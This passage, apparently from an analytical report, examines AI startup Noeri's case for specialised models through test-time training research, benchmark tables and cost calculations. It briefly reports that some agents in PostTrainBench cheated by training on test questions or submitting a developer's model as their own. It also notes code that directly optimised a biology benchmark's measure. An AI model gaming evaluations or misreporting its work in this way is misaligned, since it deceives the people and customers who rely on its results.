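Under the ordinary objective, training reinforces a program that breaks the record barely more than it reinforces programs that only equal it. Setting $\beta$ to 100 makes training push the model strongly towards the new program and away from the ones that equal the record.

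A fixed $\beta$ is hard to choose because a high value early on can let one lucky attempt dominate and make training unstable, while a low value leaves almost no signal late in the run, when improvements have become tiny. TTT-Discover sets $\beta$ separately for each starting solution by limiting how far the weighting may move the model.

### Results against people and earlier systems

The paper reports every problem the team tried. The fourth column of the table shows the best of 25,600 separate attempts by the same model without training or reuse.

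| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Separate attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an Nvidia H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | None | 5,390 | 1,161 |
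| TriMul on an Nvidia A100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | None | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Geometry contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling contest, millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |

Paul Erdős posed the overlap problem in 1955. The aim is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups, A and B, so that the most common difference $a - b$, with $a$ from A and $b$ from B, occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give no difference more than once. As $n$ grows, the lowest achievable count, divided by $n$, approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown. A clever split proves an upper limit on that constant.

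TTT-Discover's improvement was 16 times as large as the previous one, which came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that prompts frozen models to revise programs. Still, TTT-Discover's improvement closed less than 3% of the gap between the upper and lower limits that mathematicians had proved before AlphaEvolve. Sampling gpt-oss-120b 25,600 times without further training also beat AlphaEvolve, by more than a third of TTT-Discover's margin. On the second autocorrelation inequality, TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve's record, and on packing circles into a square it only tied the best known results.

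The improvement in GPU code is larger and more obviously useful. TriMul is a calculation inside AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures. On the A100 GPU, TTT-Discover's code for TriMul took less than half as long as the best human contest entry, although the code had been timed only on the H100 during training. The contest's organisers judged its strategy similar to that of the best human entries "but executed on better", and warned that its reduced numerical precision might cause instability in full-scale use. In a second GPU contest, the method did not beat the top human entry.

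Its programs would have come first in the two programming contests, which were run by the Japanese site AtCoder. In the geometry contest, the winning margin would have been 65 points in 567,000. The search for that program started from another AI's program, which would itself have placed fifth.

An experiment on TriMul shows where the improvement came from. All times are for the H100 on the team's own equipment.

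| Training | Builds on earlier solutions | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Favours the best attempt | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Favours the average | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favours the best, fixed $\beta$ | Yes | 1,484 |
| Favours the best, adaptive $\beta$ | Yes | 1,203 |

Reusing solutions brought the largest gain, and changing the weights did almost nothing without reuse. With reuse, only the versions that favoured the best attempt gained much from training. Each row gives the best program from a run, so luck may explain some of the differences. It's unlikely to explain the whole drop from 2,061 to 1,203, which took the method past the human record of 1,371.

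### A score that is quick and trustworthy

The method needs a score with many possible values. If a proof can only pass or fail a check, every attempt scores zero until one succeeds, so there is no better attempt for training to reinforce. The same happens with GRPO when a whole group fails. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call problems with pass-or-fail scores, and those that no program can check, the most important direction for future work.

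The score also has to measure what people care about, which is harder in a laboratory. The team's biology problem was to clean up data on which genes are active in individual cells. The measuring process misses many molecules, so the data contain zeros for genes that were active. The popular program MAGIC fills these in using data from similar cells. Nobody knows the true values, so the benchmark randomly splits the detected molecules into two parts and scores a program on how well its cleaned version of one part predicts the other.

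Starting from MAGIC's code, TTT-Discover raised the benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71 on blood cells and to 0.73 on a lung dataset. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, reached 0.70 and 0.71 using the same model without training it, so training added little. Some of the steps TTT-Discover added to the code directly optimise the benchmark's measure. Eric Sun, an MIT professor who reviewed the result, called the change simple and found real gains on the key measures, but said such gains may not help biologists learn anything new. The paper includes a similar disclaimer.

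Suppose one cell in 1,000 belongs to a rare type that matters in a disease. Heavier smoothing could make that cell look like its neighbours, which would hide the rare type but might still lower the average error across all cells. The search would then keep the worse tool. In TriMul, by contrast, any program that passes the correctness tests and runs faster is an improvement, whatever trick it uses.

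A biologist could test each program's conclusions with new experiments, but a sequencing run costs thousands of dollars. At $2,000 a run, scoring 25,600 attempts would cost about $51 million, compared with $500 for the model. Fifty week-long rounds would take almost a year. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of 637 American and British researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

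Automated laboratories could shorten the wait. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a robot at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that works on brewer's yeast. The robot identifies questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. But yeast is cheap and grows fast, and a robot can't speed up a mouse study or a clinical trial nearly as much.

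The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes another approach, in which the evaluation gets harder as the agent improves, because an agent stops improving once it has learned everything a fixed test can measure. This helps when a test has become too easy, but it wouldn't fix the cell benchmark, because a higher score there may not mean better biology.

### Written notes in place of new weights

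Reuse contributed so much to the result on TriMul that the weights may not have to change at all. In October, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* by keeping TTT-Discover's search and replacing its training with written notes.

The model keeps two sets of notes. One holds practical guidelines, such as which coding mistakes made earlier attempts invalid and how to avoid them. The other holds ideas that raised a score, along with when each applies and how earlier attempts used it. Every few rounds, the model reads the latest results and updates both sets. For each earlier solution, it then chooses promising ideas and writes instructions for applying them. The model gets these instructions for half of its new attempts and only the practical guidelines for the rest, so that it can also try ideas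 that aren't in the notes.

| Problem | Model | No learning | New weights | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | gpt-oss-120b | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | gpt-oss-120b | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
| Minimum overlap (lower) | Qwen3-8B | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
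| First autocorrelation (lower) | Qwen3-8B | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | Qwen3-8B | 0.944771 | 0.9472 | 0.949248 |

The notes did better than new weights in every comparison, including those on two further mathematical problems in another search system. They also used 83% to 85% less computation and about half the time. Liu and colleagues took the scores for new weights from the original papers instead of rerunning the training, so the smallest differences could be luck. On the overlap problem with the larger model, the notes beat new weights by 0.000014, while new weights beat no learning by 0.000069. The evidence that notes can match training is therefore stronger than the evidence that they beat it. All five tasks were mathematical constructions, and nobody has yet shown the same result for GPU code, where training gave its largest advantage.

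This weakens the case for Noeri's plan to train models on each customer's work. Notes now look like a cheaper way to learn than training when the search is on a single problem. They also work with closed models, and a scientist might learn something from the list of ideas that worked.

Training is probably easier to justify for repeated work. A discovery run ends after 50 rounds, but an insurer's agent might reread its notes for years, and at some volume training would be cheaper than rereading. The study doesn't include an estimate of that volume.

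### A small guide for a large model

The other October study, *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the training but applies it to a much smaller model. In its method, *Guidance-TTT*, a guide with 8 or 14 billion weights suggests in words what to change, and a large model writes the program. Only the guide's weights change. Its outputs are short, so training takes less compute, and it doesn't need to learn to write code. Having a capable large model write the program also makes it less likely that a good idea gets a bad score because of a bug.

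The large model was GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. On a problem that involves packing irregular pieces made of squares into a small area, the pair scored 91.89 out of 100, against 89.40 for the best earlier AI and 89.10 for the best human solution. On the AtCoder scheduling problem, the pair scored 850.08 million points, 1.7 million more than TTT-Discover. Each run used 3,840 attempts, about a seventh as many as TTT-Discover.

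A test with gpt-oss-120b writing the programs gives a fairer view of the training itself. Training the 8-billion-weight guide gave a score of 83.19 on the packing problem, compared with 83.72 for training gpt-oss-120b directly, and the guide cost about 58% less. The much higher score of 91.89 required a stronger model, GLM-5.2, to write the programs. GLM-5.2 wasn't enough by itself, since two other search systems that used it without a trained guide scored 78.36 and 83.80.

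Guidance-TTT suits Noeri better than the study of notes. A customer could own and train a small guide and rent a large model to carry out its suggestions, which is close to how Choi's orchestrator worked. Guidance-TTT needs only the large model's output, so in principle that model could be closed. But like the orchestrator, the guide relies on a powerful general model.

Even the small guide may be unnecessary. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave the same packing problem to four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The copies' weights were fixed, and they exchanged results through a shared folder. Together, they reached 92.2 on the same scale, slightly above Guidance-TTT, while the best of four copies that worked separately reached 89.3. This supports Noeri's interest in teams of models more than its interest in training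 them. However, separate agents can do better when computing is scarce or progress is hard to measure.

### Discovery by large general models

OpenAI's results in mathematics are a more serious challenge to training on one problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. It withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

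TTT-Discover made 25,600 attempts at each problem to improve a few numerical bounds. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of a long list of problems without being trained on any of them individually. It could also write proofs, which TTT-Discover can learn from only if a program can give partial credit. So for much of mathematics, a strong enough model doesn't need to be trained on the specific problem it is trying to solve.

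The manuscripts show less about cost, because a single prompt can set off a lot of reasoning, and nobody can compare the cost with TTT-Discover's $500 without the computing bill for each problem. They also don't show whether further training would have helped with the other 91%. OpenAI may have trained the model heavily on mathematics in advance, which would be a kind of specialisation, though one developer can do it once for everybody. Unlike published problems, which contain all the information a solver needs, a company's problem may depend on its private records.

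The protein results are closer to what Noeri wants to sell. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's general models could design new proteins through reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and OpenAI put the overall success rate at 11% (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*). If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 designs for one target would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds ($1-0.89^{20}\approx0.90$). Twenty is a practical number of experiments, unlike 25,600.

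The experiment shows that a general model can do much of the design work and use specialised biology models for the rest. Those models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result doesn't show that a general model can replace them. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, which must also be safe and work in the body.

### What Noeri offers scientists so far

Noeri's first published results include two scientific benchmarks. Noeri specialised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, and compared the result with two widely used closed models. The table shows each model's best score and cost per task.

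| Benchmark | Noeri | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugDiscoveryBench | 75.7%, $0.30 | 75.8%, $0.42 | 74.8%, $0.58 |
| LabBench2 (biology research) | 80.0%, $0.08 | 81.4%, $0.13 | 70.3%, $0.54 |

Noeri says in its introduction that its AIs outperform both rivals. But on these two tests, its system scored within the margin of error of GPT-6.2 Sol and cost 30% to 40% less. The saving is smaller when GPT-6.2 Sol runs at a lower setting, at which it scored 74.6% on the drug benchmark for $0.30. Both benchmarks score answers to set tasks, so they measure skills useful to a scientist but not the ability to make discoveries.

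Dina reports the company's argument that small models make scientific search affordable, which is strongest where a computer can check the proposals. When a proposal costs two cents and scoring it costs almost nothing, halving the model's price nearly halves the cost of the search. The model's price matters much less when proposals need laboratory tests. If testing a protein costs $100, halving the price of a two-cent proposal saves only a cent per test, but raising the share of designs that bind from 5% to 11% cuts the average number of tests per success from 20 to about nine, saving roughly $1,100. A laboratory would therefore do best to pay for whichever model makes the best proposals, and a specialised model would have to make better ones than its rivals, probably by learning from the laboratory's own past experiments.

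## The argument for many specialised AIs, premise by premise

Noeri's technical bet is easier to assess in parts. The founders don't set it out this way, but it seems to need five premises:

1. Companies have repeated tasks that produce usable feedback.
2. On those tasks, an adapted system can match a frontier model at lower cost.
3. Software can do most of the adapting.
4. The gains outlast the next frontier release.
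5. Owning the result is worth the trouble.

If each premise had an independent 80% chance of holding for a given task, all five would hold only about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). The 80% is made up, and the premises aren't independent, since a task with plenty of feedback is also easier to automate. The premises also don't have to hold for every task. If a company uses AI for 50 tasks and the premises hold for five of them, it could still be a good customer for Noeri, though the result would fall well short of the countless intelligences in the founders' essay.

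### Repeated work with usable feedback

Guestrin's XGBoost spread partly because companies keep tables of past cases with known outcomes, and the self-distillation method he worked on needs error messages or comments to learn from. Work done in language often produces neither kind of feedback. Feedback may be scarcest in the work most specific to a company, such as the insurer's letters to claimants. Code and mathematics provide clear feedback, but the large labs already train their general models on both, so the premise might hold mainly where companies have the least need for Noeri.

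Several firms that took no part in the founders' research have shown that professional work can be scored. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, has published a benchmark of legal tasks. ServiceNow and Zapier have published benchmarks for office workflows, and Wisedocs has published one for medical records. Noeri's published results include all four benchmarks. The Harvey, ServiceNow and Zapier benchmarks use a full-pass rate, which gives no credit for partly correct tasks.

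This is decent evidence that feedback can be created where it doesn't arise naturally, but somebody has to write down what counts as a good answer. An insurer would have to do that for its own letters and revise the criteria whenever a policy changed. The first premise looks true for many tasks, but whether this work is worthwhile depends on the other four premises.

### Matching a frontier model for less

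Choi's distillation research and ToolOrchestra both support the second premise, though their models were compared with older rivals and had help from larger models. Newer evidence comes from *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, a 2026 paper by Tang, Tang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, and Amazon. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. They used TVM, the compiler whose 2018 paper Guestrin co-wrote, but neither founder took part in the work.

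A compiler can make a kernel faster by cutting a calculation into tiles, moving data into quicker memory and spreading the work across the chip. These changes interact, so TVM normally searches for a good combination by trying many. The small model instead writes a complete list of changes in one go. Its training went like this:

1. TVM's search supplied lists of changes for 54,116 different calculations, and the researchers kept those that gave correct kernels with stable timings.
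2. From these records they built 60,236 examples that pair an unoptimised kernel with a good list, and 48,358 that pair a mediocre list with a better one.
3. They fine-tuned Seed-Coder-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company ByteDance, on nearly all of these.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own lists, and a program compiled and timed the results. Unreadable output earned 0, a list that TVM could apply but not compile earned 0.15, a kernel that gave wrong numbers earned 0.35, and a correct kernel earned at least 1, with a bonus for speed.

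The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded on calculations kept out of training.

| Model | New kernel: correct | New kernel: over 10 times faster than TVM's default | Improving a list: correct | Improving a list: at least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder-8B before training | 0% | 0% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| The same model after training | 91.3% | 77.7% | 92.0% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 37.0% | 45.8% | 14.2% |
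| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4% | 6.0% | 45.6% | 17.3% |

In the two "new kernel" columns, the large models received ordinary code and had to write a whole kernel in TVM's own language, while the small model only had to choose changes for TVM to make. GPT-6 Astra's 9.4% may reflect trouble with that language more than a poor grasp of optimisation, because its correct first attempts were a median of 24 times faster than the default, compared with 11 times for Opus 5 and 72 for the small model.

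All the models used the same format for improving a list, but Tang and colleagues had invented it and only their own model had been trained to use it. Every attempt was also a single shot, whereas a programmer using Opus 5 would let it compile the kernel, read the error and try again. A kernel counted as correct if it gave the right output on one random test input, which is a weak check for software that many people would run.

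So the margins probably overstate the advantage, though a 46-point lead in correctness could shrink a lot and still be a lead. The study compares the model with the frontier models on quality, not price, but a model this size should cost far less to run.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other work. TVM can produce training examples by the thousand, and a program can check them. An insurer whose staff corrected 200 letters a month would need 45 years to collect 108,594 examples. The small model's training also relied on a much larger model, Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and generated the explanations in the training data.

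#### The precedent of BloombergGPT

BloombergGPT is a well-known contrasting case. Shijie Wu and colleagues, most of them at the financial data company Bloomberg, described the language model, which has 50 billion weights, in March 2023. They trained it from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text, which took about 1.3 million hours of graphics-chip time. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks.

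OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan compared it with BloombergGPT. On ConvFinQA, a set of linked questions that require arithmetic on company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organisations in financial documents, but a much simpler program trained only for that job easily beat both.

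Bloomberg had one of the best private collections of financial text in the world, and it wasn't enough. This is strong evidence against the idea that private data guarantees a lead, but weaker evidence against Noeri's method. BloombergGPT covered a whole field and was trained from scratch, while Noeri adapts an existing open-weight model to one use. The simple name-finder that did better is closer to what Noeri sells, because it did only one job.

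#### Noeri's own results

Noeri's launch material of 16 November 2026 contained no independent performance results. Its only comparison was Choi's account of the microbiology project. A week later the company published scores on eight benchmarks, including the two scientific benchmarks on which it roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Sol. The other six are below, with each system's best score and the cost per task at that score.

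| Benchmark | Noeri | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0%, $0.13 | 55.4%, $0.52 | 40.2%, $0.06 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4%, $0.02 | 35.8%, $0.39 | 22.0%, $0.04 |
| Harvey LAB (law) | 40.5%, $0.92 | 18.5%, $6.40 | 7.7%, $1.29 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 67.8%, $0.49 | 56.0%, $0.35 | 48.9%, $0.15 |
| HealthBench Professional (health care) | 66.1%, $0.02 | 59.2%, $0.07 | 61.0%, $0.01 |
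| MLCR (medical records) | 79.9%, $0.02 | 79.9%, $0.15 | 73.5%, $0.07 |

The first four leads are large compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The lead in health care could be chance, and on medical records Noeri only tied with Opus 5.5, at about a seventh of the cost. Noeri's slogan that its AIs win "at a fraction of the cost" isn't true of every row. Its best AutomationBench score came from adapting Kimi K3.1 Pro, a larger open-weight model, and cost more per task than Opus 5.5. A version adapted from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57.5%, about the same as Opus 5.5, and cost under ten cents per task, just over a quarter of Opus 5.5's price.

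Noeri also reports PRBench scores for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash before adaptation. The model scored 48.7% at 1.8 cents a task, already well ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and cheaper. Adaptation raised this to 57.4% at 2.1 cents, or 66.0% at 13.1 cents. Part of Noeri's advantage therefore comes from picking a good, cheap model, which a customer could do without Noeri. The 57.4% result is more impressive than the 66.0% one, because it adds 8.7 points for only 0.3 cents more per task, while the higher score costs about seven times as much as the unadapted model.

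Noeri ran these tests itself, and no outside evaluator seems to have repeated them as of early December 2026. Other organisations wrote the benchmarks, which counts in Noeri's favour, and the company says the gains hold on tasks that were new to its AIs. But Noeri also chose the rival models, saying that most teams use them, and neither is its developer's strongest. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be harder to beat, though probably more expensive to run.

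A customer would also want to see Opus 5.5 with equally well-prepared instructions and tools, which might help a closed model just as much.

### Software that does the adapting

TextGrad automates writing instructions and Prismatic Synthesis automates building training data, two tasks that engineers otherwise do by hand. The third premise requires more than this, because somebody still has to decide what to train on, how to score the results and when to stop, and those decisions may be most of the work.

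In the compiler study, for example, training ran largely without human labels, but ten researchers designed it. Tang and colleagues invented a compact notation for the lists of changes and weighted the most important numbers in each list four times as heavily as the explanations during training. They also chose the reward levels and measured how much a kernel's timing varies between runs, so that the model wouldn't earn a bonus for noise. None of this would transfer directly to claim letters, so Noeri might need comparable design work for each customer.

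PostTrainBench, which Ben Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, provides some outside evidence on whether AI can make such decisions. AI agents had ten hours and one graphics chip to train a small model for a given test. The best agent averaged about 23%, compared with 51% for the versions that the models' own developers had trained for general use. But on the narrow skill of calling software functions correctly, an agent got a small Google model to 89%, while Google's version scored 67%.

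That is roughly the pattern Noeri needs, since it sells narrow improvements. The agents are several generations old, and current ones would presumably do better. But some of them cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or by handing in a developer's finished model as their own work. This is more troubling for an automated service, because an insurer might not notice for months that its new agent had memorised the letters used to test it. Noeri says it has safeguards to make every result trustworthy. The premise seems likely to become true for tasks with a good test, but it depends heavily on that test.

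### Gains that outlast the next release

Guestrin's work on continual learning is the founders' main contribution to the fourth premise, since a system that keeps learning could in principle keep its lead. BloombergGPT shows how the premise can fail when a company pays once to adapt a model and a later general model does the job as well or costs much less.

The compiler study offers some reassurance here. Seed-Coder-8B dates from June 2025, while Opus 5 came out in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. So on this one task, good training data made up for more than a year of progress in frontier models. Both frontier models now have successors, which Tang and colleagues didn't test.

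Whether the money comes back depends on how often the company does the task. Let $C$ be the one-off cost of adaptation, $n$ the number of tasks a month, $p$ the frontier model's cost per task and $c$ the adapted model's. If prices stay put, the company recovers its money after

$$t=\frac{C}{n\,(p-c)}\ \text{months}.$$

If the frontier price falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$ after $m$ months, and the company hasn't recovered its money by then, the time becomes

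$$t=m+\frac{C-n\,m\,(p_1-c)}{n\,(p_2-c)}.$$

The medical-records benchmark is close to work that insurers do. Noeri's cheapest version scored 79.3% on it at about 0.48 cents a task, and Opus 5.5 scored 79.9% at 14.7 cents. An insurer that paid $50,000 for the adaptation and had 40,000 such tasks a month would save 14.2 cents a task, or about $5,690 a month. The $50,000 and the 40,000 tasks are both assumptions, and Noeri's home page gives no price.

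| What happens | Monthly saving | Months to recover $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier price stays at 14.7 cents | $5,690 | 9 |
| It halves after six months | $5,690, then $2,750 | 12 |
| It halves after six months, and the adapted model costs $1,500 a month to look after | $4,190, then $1,250 | 26 |
| It falls by 90% after six months | $5,690, then $400 | 46 |
| The insurer would otherwise have used Opus 5.5 at low effort, for 4.5 cents | $1,620 | 31 |

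A 90% fall is plausible. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. With a 90% fall and the $1,500 of upkeep, the insurer would never get its money back.

The last row doesn't depend on a new release, because Opus 5.5 already has a low-effort setting. That setting scored 75.8%, which may be no worse than 79.3% given the uncertainty in the scores. A fair calculation compares the adapted model with the cheapest alternative that is good enough. A fall in the price of open-weight models wouldn't make the investment worthwhile either, because running the adapted model for free would save only another $190 a month.

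The number of tasks matters more than any of this. With 400,000 tasks a month, the insurer would recover the $50,000 in under four weeks at the current price, long before a new model could spoil the investment. With 4,000 a month, it would take more than seven years even if prices never moved. Volume matters in the same way for Amazon's compiler model, which saves machine time. TVM's search took 50 minutes on one matrix multiplication, and the trained model took just over one minute. If all 54,116 searches behind the training data had taken 50 minutes each, the model would have to handle about 55,000 new kernels to save as much machine time as those searches used.

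The comparison also depends on quality. Suppose a new frontier model gets five more tasks in every hundred right than the adapted one, and each mistake costs $3 of staff time to fix. The frontier model would then save $6,000 a month in corrections, more than the adapted model saves at today's price. The same calculation favours Noeri where it leads on quality. In law, its 22-point lead over Opus 5.5 would probably be worth more to a firm than the difference in running cost, although a lawyer would still need to check everything because the system fully completes only 40% of tasks.

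A company can also reuse its letters, corrections and tests to train a newer open-weight model when one comes out, so the second adaptation should cost less than the first. Cursor does this with its coding model, but it has enormous traffic, and coding is its whole business. For a firm with modest volume, the premise looks doubtful unless adaptation becomes very cheap, which depends on automating it.

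### Whether ownership is worth the trouble

XGBoost users automatically had full ownership of their models, since the finished trees sat on their own computers. Owning a language model is more of a burden, because the owner has to host it, secure it, test each update and answer for its mistakes, or pay somebody else to. The founders' essay also defends ownership on grounds of diversity, but a finance director is more likely to ask how the cost compares with renting.

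Companies have mostly preferred to rent AI models. Menlo Ventures, which later led Noeri's funding round, reported in mid-2025 that open-weight models handled 13% of companies' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. Menlo also has a large stake in Anthropic, which sells closed models, and the survey is more than a year old. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, but the companies surveyed still mostly chose closed models when they could have had more control.

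Real cases support the founders' comparison of a central AI to a consultant who "can change its terms at will". In June 2025 Varun Mohan, who ran the coding company Windsurf, said that Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. Press reports had said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Few insurers compete with their AI supplier as Windsurf did. But an insurer that has built its claims process around one rented model would still gain some protection from owning a model, even if ownership never reduced its day-to-day costs.

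Ownership also has limits. The adapted models in Noeri's published results all start from DeepSeek or Kimi models, which Chinese companies developed. A customer can keep such a model permanently, but the customer's own security rules may prohibit using it.

#### Rival routes to a customised model

A company that accepts all five premises must still choose a supplier. Tinker, the service from Thinking Machines Lab that Wheatley compares with Noeri, is for people who know how to train models. They write the training procedure and choose an open-weight model, and Tinker runs the work on its own chips. It trains a small set of added weights, which customers can download and run elsewhere. Yuksekgonul, Choi, Guestrin and their co-authors used Tinker for the TTT-Discover experiments, so it is both a competitor to Noeri and a tool for Noeri's kind of work.

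The large labs have let customers customise their closed models. In 2025 OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model to customers, who supplied example tasks and a program to grade the answers, and paid $100 per hour of training. That December Amazon launched Nova Forge, which lets customers mix their own data into an earlier stage of the Nova models' training.

| Route | Who does the adapting | Who holds the weights |
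|---|---|---|
| Tinker | The customer's engineers | The customer, who can download the added weights |
| OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning | OpenAI's software, with the customer's tasks and grader | OpenAI |
| Noeri | Noeri's system and staff, with the customer's approval | The customer, if the model is open-weight |

A lab's own service starts from a strong model and runs it for the customer. But the adaptation works only with that model, so if the lab retires it, the customer has to start again. Tinker avoids this but needs engineers whom an ordinary insurer doesn't employ. Noeri's market is companies that want to own the result but can't do the training themselves.

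Kore.ai's Autoloop also keeps tuning agents after they go live. Kore.ai, which makes software for company agents, launched it about six weeks before Noeri's launch, according to Riley (2026) in *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents*.

The third premise is commercially awkward for Noeri because its advantage would be how well its system adapts models. If automating that work stays hard, Noeri needs many engineers and its service stays expensive. If the work becomes easy enough for any good coding agent, an insurer could have a rented frontier model run Tinker and own a specialised AI without hiring Noeri.
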